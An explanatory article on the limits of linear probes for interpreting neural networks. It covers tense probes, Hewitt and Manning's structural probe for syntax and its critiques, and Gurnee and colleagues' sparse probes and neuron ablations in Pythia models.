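# The limits of linear probes for interpreting neural networks: correlation, causal use and cooperation among neurons

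## What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a simple statistical model, usually a linear classifier or a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The network stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on new inputs, the internal activity contains information about the property that a weighted sum can extract. Researchers have used probes to look for parts of speech, syntax trees, sentiment, places, dates and signs of deception inside language models. But a good score does not show that the network relies on the property, or how the network's parts combine to produce it.

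### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic on a list of numbers and passes on a new list. An *activation* is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network outputs for a given input. Activations vary with the input, while the network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed once training ends.

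Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one list of numbers per token, the token's embedding. Such a list is a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Each layer then has two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

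$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector once the attention module has added its part. This running sum is the *residual stream*. At any layer it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier modules have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, set out.

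Inside the MLP, a matrix expands the vector into a longer list, a nonlinear function acts on each entry separately (for instance, by setting negative numbers to zero), and a second matrix shrinks the list back to its original length. A *neuron* is one entry of the longer list after the nonlinear function. Because the function acts on each entry separately, a single neuron can have its own meaning, although many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Entries of the residual stream are not special in this way, and a concept may lie along any *direction* there, meaning any weighted combination of all the entries. A linear probe is a tool for finding such directions.

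### A probe for tense

Verb tense is a convenient example because its labels are easy to agree on. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied it in two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They assembled 1,543 sentences labeled for tense and for aspect (whether an event is completed, ongoing or repeated). They ran the sentences through each model, recorded the activations at every layer, merged each sentence's token vectors into one, and fitted a separate classifier for each layer. They computed the final score on 281 sentences from a different collection.

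With only two classes, past and present, the whole probe fits on one line:

$$p(\text{past}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the recorded activation, $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The product $w \cdot h$ is the sum of the entries of $h$, each multiplied by its weight. We fit the probe by choosing the $w$ and $b$ that make the predicted probabilities agree as closely as possible with the labels of the training sentences. The vector $w$ is called the *probe direction*, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the predicted probability of "past".

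The tense probes of Klerings and colleagues reached a perfect F1 score of 1.0 in both models at the best layer (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). But the score was already above 0.9 at the embedding layer, before any attention module or MLP had processed the input. English verb forms mostly show their tense, so much of the information the probe detected was already in the words.

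In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small nonlinear probe could tell past from present tense using the output of sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into one vector. They used 100,000 training and 10,000 test sentences, with no main-verb form occurring in both sets, so memorising that "drove" is past would not help the probe at test time. The probe reached 89.5% accuracy on an encoder trained to translate English into French. It reached 89.2% on the same architecture with random weights and ready-made word vectors as input, so training the encoder added almost nothing to the score.

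Conneau and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in ordinary text. The label was the tense of the main verb, which was also the majority tense of the sentence in 95.2% of the test sentences. A probe could therefore do well by tracking verbs in general, which is why a plain average of the word vectors did about as well (89.1%).

A linear probe can also miss information that is present if its labels are badly chosen, so a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished white stones from black ones in its activations with only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of the layers they probed.

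### Three claims behind one score

Suppose a probe for tense is 99% accurate. The weakest conclusion is that tense is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations of inputs outside the training set. The score supports this directly if it beats baselines such as a classifier that sees only the words, a probe on an untrained network, or a probe trained on random labels (a control task).

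A stronger claim is that the network *causally uses* tense, meaning that changing the tense information inside the network would change the output in the way that information predicts. No probe score, however high, can establish this, because the probe is fitted only to activations and labels. If someone rewired all the later layers to ignore tense, the probe's weights and score would stay the same.

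Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to interpretability. The bottom rung concerns association (does A correlate with B?), the middle rung intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top rung counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In their example, a classifier predicts from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded at that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

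Showing that a network uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention. *Ablation* sets a neuron's activation, or the activation along a direction, to zero or a reference value and measures how the output changes. *Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. *Steering* adds a direction to the activations during a run to change the network's behaviour.

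Klerings and colleagues took this step for tense. When they added a past-tense direction to Llama's residual stream at the right moment, "It is snowing" became "It was snowing". On open-ended prompts, steering produced an intact sentence in the target tense 94% of the time for Llama and 96% for Qwen. This is good evidence that the models' output depends on something along those directions, but the percentages come from the best combination of layer and steering strength in a wide search. When the task was to repeat a given sentence or to shift its tense, the best result was 73%. Steering also often changed the content along with the tense. In one example, Llama was steered towards the present and wrote about a 25-year-old vegetarian instead of a sunset over the ocean.

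The researchers computed the directions from the average activation of each tense, corrected for the spread within it, rather than taking them from the probes. So the experiment supports a causal role for a tense direction in each model, but it did not test the weight vector of the probe with the perfect score.

The most ambitious conclusion is that *particular neurons jointly compute* tense. A probe trained on neurons doesn't show this, because $w$ weights each neuron to best predict the label, and the network may combine the same neurons quite differently. Suppose two neurons both become active on past-tense verbs. In one network, the later layers need only one of them, so ablating either alone does no harm, but ablating both destroys verb agreement. In another network, the later layers respond only when both are active, so ablating either one destroys verb agreement. The two networks yield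 the same probe if their activations are the same.

To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to ablate the neurons separately and together and compare the effects. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure et al., 2025) addresses this kind of claim when it objects that probing "captures correlations with labels but ignores cooperation".

### From thermometers to hypotheses

Researchers began training classifiers on word vectors in 2015, but the name "linear classifier probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers, because the probes take measurements at many places at once without influencing the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last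 block measured.

A later layer cannot contain more information about the photograph than an earlier one, because each layer computes its output from the layer before. But the class becomes easier for a linear classifier to extract with depth. Alain and Bengio concluded that networks produce computationally useful representations, which is different from increasing the quantity of information. A linear probe therefore measures the form in which information is available. Their paper also gave an early warning that probe results need a baseline. In a small network for handwritten digits, random, untrained layers were enough to cut the probe error from 8% to 2%.

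The view of a probe as a thermometer was modest, but a few later researchers went further and held that a linear probe, unlike a more complex one, reveals the features that the network itself uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) explains the general problem with this claim. The original model learns one task, such as predicting the next word, and the probe is trained separately on another, such as naming the tense. The model only supplies the activations, and its own task plays no part in training the probe. The probe's success therefore leaves open whether the model uses the information the probe finds, which early work had largely assumed it did. By then, some intervention studies had found that the model used this information, and others had found that it did not.

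Absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to defend, but Belinkov did not recommend abandoning probes. With good controls, researchers can still make relative claims about how easy a property is to extract. Probing is also limited because researchers have to choose the property in advance, so it favours concepts that somebody has already thought of and labelled.

By 2026 this was close to the textbook position, at least in the survey by Barez and colleagues. They arrange methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal and place probes on the correlational side, with other methods that locate information. Probing alone does not meet their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internals produce its behaviour. They accept probes for showing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing for sensitive information, and early detection.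 They reject inferring causal use from a high score, inferring absence from a low score, and using probe results to evaluate a model's safety. They consider probes most useful for generating hypotheses that patching or steering can then test.

### The case for probes

The most obvious argument for linear probes is that they are quick and easy to train. Fitting a linear classifier in the standard way is a convex problem, so the fitting procedure cannot get stuck in a merely local optimum. The network under study has to process each input only once, and the researcher can then work from stored activations. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but could read 6,000 per second from disk when training probes. Interventions require new runs of the network for every neuron, direction or layer tested, and Joshi and colleagues point out that they often also require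 people to annotate the outputs.

Probes are also more precise than much interpretability work. The researcher has to name a concept, supply labelled examples of it and accept the resulting score, even if it is disappointing. Conneau and colleagues valued the simplicity of the question, which makes biases easier to control than in a complex task. They also valued being able to run the same test on any architecture that produces a vector, which let them compare recurrent and convolutional encoders on equal terms.

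There is also a decent argument for keeping the probe linear. An MLP first multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, and each row of that matrix computes a weighted sum of the same form as $w \cdot h$. If a linear probe can detect tense, the next MLP could in principle compute it with a single row. However, Lee and colleagues note that the mathematical results predicting linear representations apply only to a model's final layer, and that some concepts take other shapes. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle.

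## Hewitt and Manning's structural probe for syntax

Syntax is harder to probe than tense, which takes one label per sentence, because syntax consists of relations among all the words of a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced a linear probe designed to recover all of these relations at once. Much later work on syntax in language models builds on this probe or criticizes it.

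### Sentences as trees

Linguists often describe the syntax of a sentence with a *dependency tree*, in which every word except the root attaches to another word, its head. The root is usually the main verb. Hewitt (2019), in the blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The root is "was". "Chef" attaches to "was" as its subject, "went" attaches to "chef" because the relative clause describes the chef, "to" attaches to "went", and "store" attaches to "to".

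The *tree distance* between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Chef" and "was" are six words apart in the sentence but only one link apart in the tree, while "store" is next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree. The link between "chef" and "was" shows that the chef is out of food, which helps in predicting how the story continues. Hewitt expected to find syntax inside language models because a network trained to predict text would benefit from getting such cases right.

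The tree distances between all pairs of words determine the tree, apart from the direction of its links, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1. A probe that predicts all the distances correctly has therefore recovered the tree.

### The probe step by step

The probe starts from the vector $h_i$ that the network has computed for each word, which in the larger version of the language model BERT is a list of 1,024 numbers. The only thing the probe learns is a matrix $B$. It has one column for each entry of the vector and some chosen number of rows, $k$. Multiplying a word's vector by $B$ produces $k$ weighted sums of its entries. The predicted tree distance between two words is the squared distance between their transformed vectors:

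$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2.$$

In other words, we subtract one word's vector from the other's, multiply the difference by $B$, square the $k$ resulting numbers and add them up.

Training adjusts $B$ to bring these predictions close to the true tree distances $d_T$ in a collection of sentences with known trees:

$$\min_B \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|s_\ell|^2}\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,d_{T}(w_i,w_j)-\lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2\Big|.$$

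The outer sum runs over sentences and the inner sum over pairs of words in each sentence. Dividing by the squared sentence length $|s_\ell|^2$ keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total.

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not settle why. A possible reason is geometric. Suppose three words attach to the same verb. Each is at tree distance 1 from the verb and 2 from each of the other two words. With ordinary distances, any two of the three would have to lie on exactly opposite sides of the verb, which is impossible for all three pairs at once. With squared distances, we can place each word one unit from the verb along its own perpendicular axis. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between any two of them is then 1 + 1 = 2, as required. The same construction works for any tree if there are enough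 dimensions.

To parse a new sentence, the researcher computes the predicted distance between every pair of words and finds the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Since distances do not show which of two linked words is the head, a second probe with its own matrix uses the squared length $\lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$ to predict each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The deeper of two linked words is the dependent. In the example, "was" has depth 0, "chef" 1 and "store" 4.

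### ELMo and BERT in 2019

Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo, a recurrent network, and to two sizes of BERT, a transformer. All three had been trained on English text without syntax trees. The sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* part of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English. The main score, called the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), was the percentage of true links that appeared in the recovered tree, ignoring direction and punctuation.

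Hewitt and Manning used four baselines to measure how well sentence structure can be predicted without learned syntax. The simplest links each word to the next. The second applies the probe to ELMo's vectors for single words, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence. The third replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sentence, where a word's weight halves with each step of distance. The fourth passes ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent layer with random, untrained weights.

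| Representation | Correct links (UUAS, %) | Correlation with tree distance | Correct root (%) | Correlation with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbours | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo word vectors | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Weighted average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
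| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain gets almost half the links right because English words often attach to a neighbour. The random layer does better, although its trees are mostly small variations on the chain. BERT-large beats the random layer by nearly 23 points. This is a much larger gap than Conneau and colleagues found for tense, where training the encoder added almost nothing to the probe's score.

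The probe worked best on layers in the middle of the BERT models, layer 7 of 12 in BERT-base and layers 15 and 16 of 24 in BERT-large. Hewitt and Manning also restricted the number of rows in $B$ to see how many dimensions the tree information needs. Accuracy stopped improving at 64 to 128 rows, a small fraction of the 768 or 1,024 dimensions available. All three models needed about the same number, which the researchers found curious.

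### What the geometry leaves open

Hewitt and Manning called their results evidence that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". Their hypothesis about the form of this embedding was deliberately strict, since it required one linear transformation to give the right distance for every pair of words in every sentence. They did not claim to have measured "syntactic knowledge broadly construed", and they expected a deep network used as a probe to parse more accurately.

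In the blog post, Hewitt says that a probe answers the question "does my model encode X phenomenon in a manner extractable by my probe?", which does not settle whether the model has learned syntax. Hewitt also suggests that tree distance could explain subject–verb agreement, since a verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to any noun between them. In four example sentences, the probe kept the subject and verb close even as more plural nouns came between them, although the recovered trees contained other errors. Hewitt left a systematic study for later and pointed out that the model had already seen the correct verb form.

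The probe also doesn't identify which attention modules or neurons contributed the tree information. $B$ acts on whole word vectors, so each of its rows can mix hundreds of entries, and in BERT each vector is a sum of what many earlier modules have added. The individual rows of $B$ have no fixed meaning either, because the predicted distances depend only on the product $B^\top B$. Rotating the transformed space changes the rows but leaves every distance the same. A textbook algorithm that runs outside the network then turns the distances into a tree. The 2019 experiment shows that tree distance is decodable, but not that later layers use it.

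### The same matrix with another loss

Even as a measurement of what is decodable, the score depends on choices that have nothing to do with the network. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the matrix $B$ and its number of parameters but trained it with the loss function of an ordinary parser. For each sentence, this loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus that of the minimum spanning tree:

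$$\sum_{(i,j)\in t} d_B(w_i,w_j)\;-\;\min_{t'}\sum_{(i,j)\in t'} d_B(w_i,w_j).$$

The parser's loss falls to zero once the true tree is the shortest one. The parser therefore only has to place linked words close together and other words farther apart, whereas the structural probe has to get every distance right.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the parser and the structural probe on the final layer of a multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser recovered more syntactic links in seven of them, with a lead of 11.1 points in English. The structural probe did better in all nine on the correlation between predicted and true distances. That advantage largely disappeared when they recomputed the distances from each method's recovered tree, which left an average difference of 0.0006. So the same vectors seem to hold more or less syntax depending on the training loss and the metric. Hall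 Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, the share of links recovered, because it is already well understood in the parsing literature.

The restriction to linear transformations matters too. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, again kept the number of parameters fixed, but passed the distance through an exponential function known as a radial basis function kernel:

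$$d(h_i,h_j)^2 = 2-2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert Bh_i-Bh_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets the scale. UUAS rose in all six languages tested, from 58.0 to 62.8 in English and from 48.5 to 57.0 in Tamil. The English scores are well below the 2019 scores, partly because the vectors came from the last layer of a multilingual model. Two other nonlinear kernels did not consistently improve the results, so flexibility alone does not explain the improvement.

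White and colleagues point out that this kernel resembles the formula BERT's attention modules use to compare words, and they suggest that syntax may be stored in a form that suits attention. The resemblance is exact only if the transformed vectors all have length one, and the vectors they probed came from the last layer, which doesn't feed into any attention module. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the kernel's squared distance can never exceed 2, so the probe mainly learns to tell close words apart, which raises UUAS. Its distances correlated better with tree distance than the linear probe's did in only three of the six languages.

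### Nonsense words

In ordinary text, a probe can predict many syntactic links from meaning. "Drank" and "coffee" probably belong together wherever they occur in a sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tried to remove this cue with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They took the test sentences of an English treebank and replaced words with invented, English-looking ones that had the same part of speech and ending, so the correct tree stayed the same. They trained their probes on normal sentences and tested them on the nonsense ones, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a later variant of BERT) and GPT-2.

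Every score fell. UUAS with the parser-style probe dropped by 15.4 points on average, though BERT still beat a baseline of word vectors and word positions by 20.4 points. The structural probe did worse when Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and returns the tree built from the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline in distance correlation shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking neighbouring words.

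Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that these drops may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than a lack of syntax in BERT, because the probes had never seen invented words in training. They criticize papers that cite probing results as proof of syntactic knowledge, but note that Hewitt and Manning had been more cautious. They add that even a perfect score would prove little, because trees without directions or labels greatly simplify syntax. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, compared with about a billion once links have directions and labels.

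### Neighbours, depth and familiar heads

Average scores also don't show which links a probe gets right. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined this for Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and BERT-large in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They tested the structural probe and an extension of it, the polar probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each link. They used natural text and 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one property at a time.

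The distance between linked words in the sentence affected the probe's accuracy most. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a gap of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree, and at depth 10 the trained probe did no better than raw distances between the activations. The predictability of the words made little difference. This is slightly at odds with the Jabberwocky result, but an unexpected real word still has its usual meaning and grammar, which an invented word lacks.

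The polar probe's most damaging failure was on very ordinary sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", and it parsed sentences of this type wrongly more often than correctly. Results were somewhat better for BERT-large, perhaps because it reads in both directions. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to favour links between neighbouring words, since most links in the training text are of that kind. They also suggest that the models may store syntax in a nonlinear form or represent these sentences badly. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations, but they show that the probes recover syntax far better than baselines that use raw activations or word distance.

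Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored 42 types of grammatical link separately in five models. In BERT-base, links in fixed expressions and passives scored highest, while adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them", were among the lowest. Three properties of the link types accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy: the average distance between the two words, the spread of that distance, and the diversity of the head words. The diversity measure counts similar words as partly the same, and each additional bit of diversity was associated with a drop in accuracy of about eight percentage points.

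Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the last finding as a limit on how abstract the models' representations are, since a fully abstract notion of "object", for example, should not depend on which verbs take objects. The finding could also reflect a limit of the probe, which has to fit every verb with a single matrix. Vigneaux and colleagues also say it is "not yet proven" that the models use the structure these probes detect.

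### Probe scores and grammatical performance

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters to see whether those with better probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, as one might expect if models relied on the trees that probes recover. Manning was a co-author. The study measured grammatical performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of minimally different sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

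Scores from the structural probe explained about 5% of the differences between models in overall accuracy, which is not statistically significant. Scores from a probe trained to find each word's head explained none of them. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only the agreement of words like "herself" with the noun they refer to showed a significant relation. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even this result, because a control probe for similarity of word meaning, which has nothing to do with syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

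They also checked whether, in difficult sentences, the probe had found the single link that should decide the case, such as the one between subject and verb. In three of four test sets, for most models, the probe succeeded where the model failed, or the reverse, in roughly 40–60% of cases, about what coin flips would produce.

This is good evidence against using a probe score as a stand-in for grammatical ability, but weaker evidence about whether models use tree information. Models can differ in accuracy for many reasons besides the quality of their trees, and a model could depend on tree information that a particular probe extracts badly. Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their study does not rule out that possibility.

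### Structure outside the training labels

A probe can also detect distinctions that its labels do not contain. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using labels from Universal Dependencies, the most common annotation scheme for such trees. They then compared three kinds of question: "What did she see him eat?", "What did she expect him to eat?" and "What did she think he ate?" The tree distance between the pronoun and the last verb is 1 in all three, so a probe that had learned only tree distance would predict the same distance each time.

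The predicted distance between the pronoun and the verb was longer in "expect him to eat" than in "see him eat", and shorter in "think he ate". This held at most layers of every model, with typical shifts of 0.1 to 0.3 on a baseline of 2 to 3. The extra "to" could explain the longer distance but not the shorter one. The difference between the two kinds of clause remained when Chen and Chin used "expect" in both ("expect he ate", "expect him to eat").

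Chen and Chin prefer an explanation from Noam Chomsky's theory of phases. In this theory, grammar builds sentences in chunks, and a clause with a tensed verb forms its own chunk. Words inside one chunk would then have more similar representations. But "he ate" also differs from "him eat" in the form of both words and in the agreement between them, and comparing probe distances cannot rule out these differences as the cause. Chen and Chin therefore added an activation-patching experiment, but they still leave open whether the models' behaviour relies on the structure they found.

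## Gurnee and colleagues' probes for neurons, places and dates

Hewitt and Manning's probe works on whole word vectors, but in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to a handful of neurons. Later that year, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used unrestricted linear probes to extract a world map and a timeline from a language model. Both studies also intervened on individual neurons, with mixed results.

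### Probes with a handful of neurons

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Gurnee and colleagues applied such probes to MLP neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe applies a threshold to the activation of one neuron.

Choosing which neurons to probe is hard because each layer of the largest model in the study has 16,384 of them, which makes about 134 million possible pairs and far more larger groups. The simplest method scores each neuron by its mean difference, the average activation when the feature is present minus the average when it is absent. It then fits a logistic regression to the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. A second method, adaptive thresholding, trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains, and repeats until $k$ remain. A third searches for the provably best group, but this is feasible only for small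 $k$, and the search often hit its one-minute limit.

The simple ranking did almost as well as the more computationally intensive search. With one neuron, both reached an average F1 score of 0.83. With eight, the ranking reached 0.89 and the search 0.90. Even eight random neurons reached 0.755, so many neurons carry some information about these features. But every method began with a shortlist of the neurons whose mean activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. A neuron with the same mean activation in both cases would be unlikely to make that list, even if it mattered in combination with another neuron.

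Gurnee and colleagues expected a small $k$ to reduce memorisation, because a probe with three weights is much less able to fit accidental patterns in its training examples than one with 16,384. They hoped its success would be a more reliable sign that the network represents the feature explicitly and uses it later. The argument about memorisation is sound, but it doesn't follow that the network uses the feature, since a single neuron can correlate with a label without affecting the output. A small probe can also find the wrong concept. If the training data consist only of the names of politicians and of other people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from a neuron for politics in general.

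The study covered more than 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, natural and programming languages, compound words and facts about people. It used seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models.

### Three neurons for "social security"

Pythia models receive "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from its parts. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect such compounds, using 21 of them. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word plus some other word, and 4,000 ending in some other word plus its second word. The probe received only the activations at the last token.

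Many single neurons separated these passages almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", but in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*.

Gurnee and colleagues examined three polysemantic neurons from the same layer of the model with 1 billion parameters. All three responded to "social security" and mostly did not respond to phrases containing only one of the two words, but each also responded to many other things, sometimes more strongly. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

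As a simplified example, suppose each of three neurons outputs 1 for "social security" and for a set of other phrases, and the three sets do not overlap. The neurons' outputs then add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 identifies the phrase, although no single neuron can.

Sparse probing can therefore find groups of neurons whose evidence adds together, so the objection that probing ignores cooperation is only partly right. Addition is a limited form of cooperation, though, because each neuron's contribution to the sum doesn't depend on the other two. The comparison of activations also shows only that later layers *could* use the sum.

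### Is it superposition?

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this case as *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. They believed it was the first example of neurons in superposition in a real language model. Two-word phrases suit this kind of coding because only one can end at each token, so the network never has to represent two at once.

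They also worked out an idealised example. Suppose a network has to store $n$ features in two dimensions, and only one is ever present. It can place the features at equal intervals around a circle of radius $\alpha$. When feature $i$ is present, the signal for feature $j$ is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi|i-j|}{n}+b\right).$$

For the signal to be 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, we need $\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)=1$ and $b=-\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$. With five features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.4 and $b$ is about −0.4. With 100 features, they are about 507 and −506. As more features share the space, the weights have to be larger and $b$ more negative.

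Gurnee and colleagues found this combination of large input weights and negative constants mainly in the first quarter of the layers, which fits the idea that early neurons assemble tokens into phrases. They call this evidence suggestive. The construction describes features compressed in the residual stream and assumes one neuron per feature, so it does not directly model three neurons sharing many phrases. Other causes could produce the same weight pattern.

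Polysemantic neurons alone are weak evidence of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that a network could store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even if the network had dimensions to spare. Gurnee and colleagues tested this alternative by comparing single neurons with random mixtures of neurons. The best neurons predicted the compounds better than the best mixtures, so the neurons are not just an arbitrary set of axes. Gurnee and colleagues' case for superposition also assumes that the models represent more features than they have neurons. They argued that this is plausible because internet text contains a huge number of names and phrases, but they did not count the features. In 2026, Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language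 models as a hypothesis.

### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues expected a network to reserve whole neurons for a few broad and important features, such as the language of a text. They averaged each neuron's activations over passages from the European Parliament and trained one-neuron probes to identify the language. In several models they found a neuron that was active on French text and almost nowhere else, apart from French names and similar words in other languages.

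In this case, Gurnee and colleagues did test causal use, by setting the neuron's activation to zero throughout and measuring the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts the next token. In the smallest model, with about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. The loss on other languages barely changed.

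The 8% effect is strong evidence that the small model uses its French neuron. The 0.2% effect suggests that the large model either makes little use of its French neuron or has other neurons that have the same function. Ablating one neuron at a time cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The probes were accurate in both models, even though the effects of ablation differed by a factor of 40.

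*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that Gurnee co-authored, examined German neurons in the smallest Pythia model at many points during training. It found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85. For most of these neurons, ablating the neuron on its own had no noticeable effect on the loss.

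One neuron in layer 3 was a clear exception. Fixing it at its average activation on English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10% in the fully trained model. Its F1 score for detecting German had reached 0.9 by the 13th saved checkpoint, but at the 20th checkpoint ablating it still raised the loss by only 0.4%. The model apparently learned to detect German before it came to rely on this neuron.

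Part of the German neuron's eventual effect came from its cooperation with neurons in later layers. Those neurons recognise common three-token sequences in German and help continue them, but only if the German neuron is active. On 189 such sequences, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss. Quirke and colleagues picked sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the figure does not describe German text in general. The result still shows that later layers depend on the German neuron, which the accuracy of a German probe would not reveal.

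### Limits that the researchers acknowledged

Gurnee and colleagues wrote that probing "offers limited insight into causation", and one of their own negative results illustrates this. They found neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. But ablating any one of these neurons had very little effect when the model classified people by the same properties. The model may have computed the property earlier, with the neurons only responding to the result, or several neurons may have held the same information.

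Sparse probes also cannot detect a feature that the network builds up over several layers, because each probe uses neurons from only one layer. When three neurons predict a feature much better than one, the cause may be superposition, but the probe may instead have combined narrower features into a *union*, such as an "athlete" detector built from separate neurons for baseball, basketball and soccer players. It may also have formed a *composition*, such as "living female soccer player" from one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Researchers can recognise a union by checking whether only one of the neurons is active at a time. This check cannot distinguish composition from superposition, because the neurons are active together in both cases.

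Probes that select the smallest sufficient group of neurons also miss redundant ones. If two neurons carry the same information, the second adds nothing to the prediction, so the probe leaves it out. To find all the relevant neurons, researchers have to remove those already found and search again.

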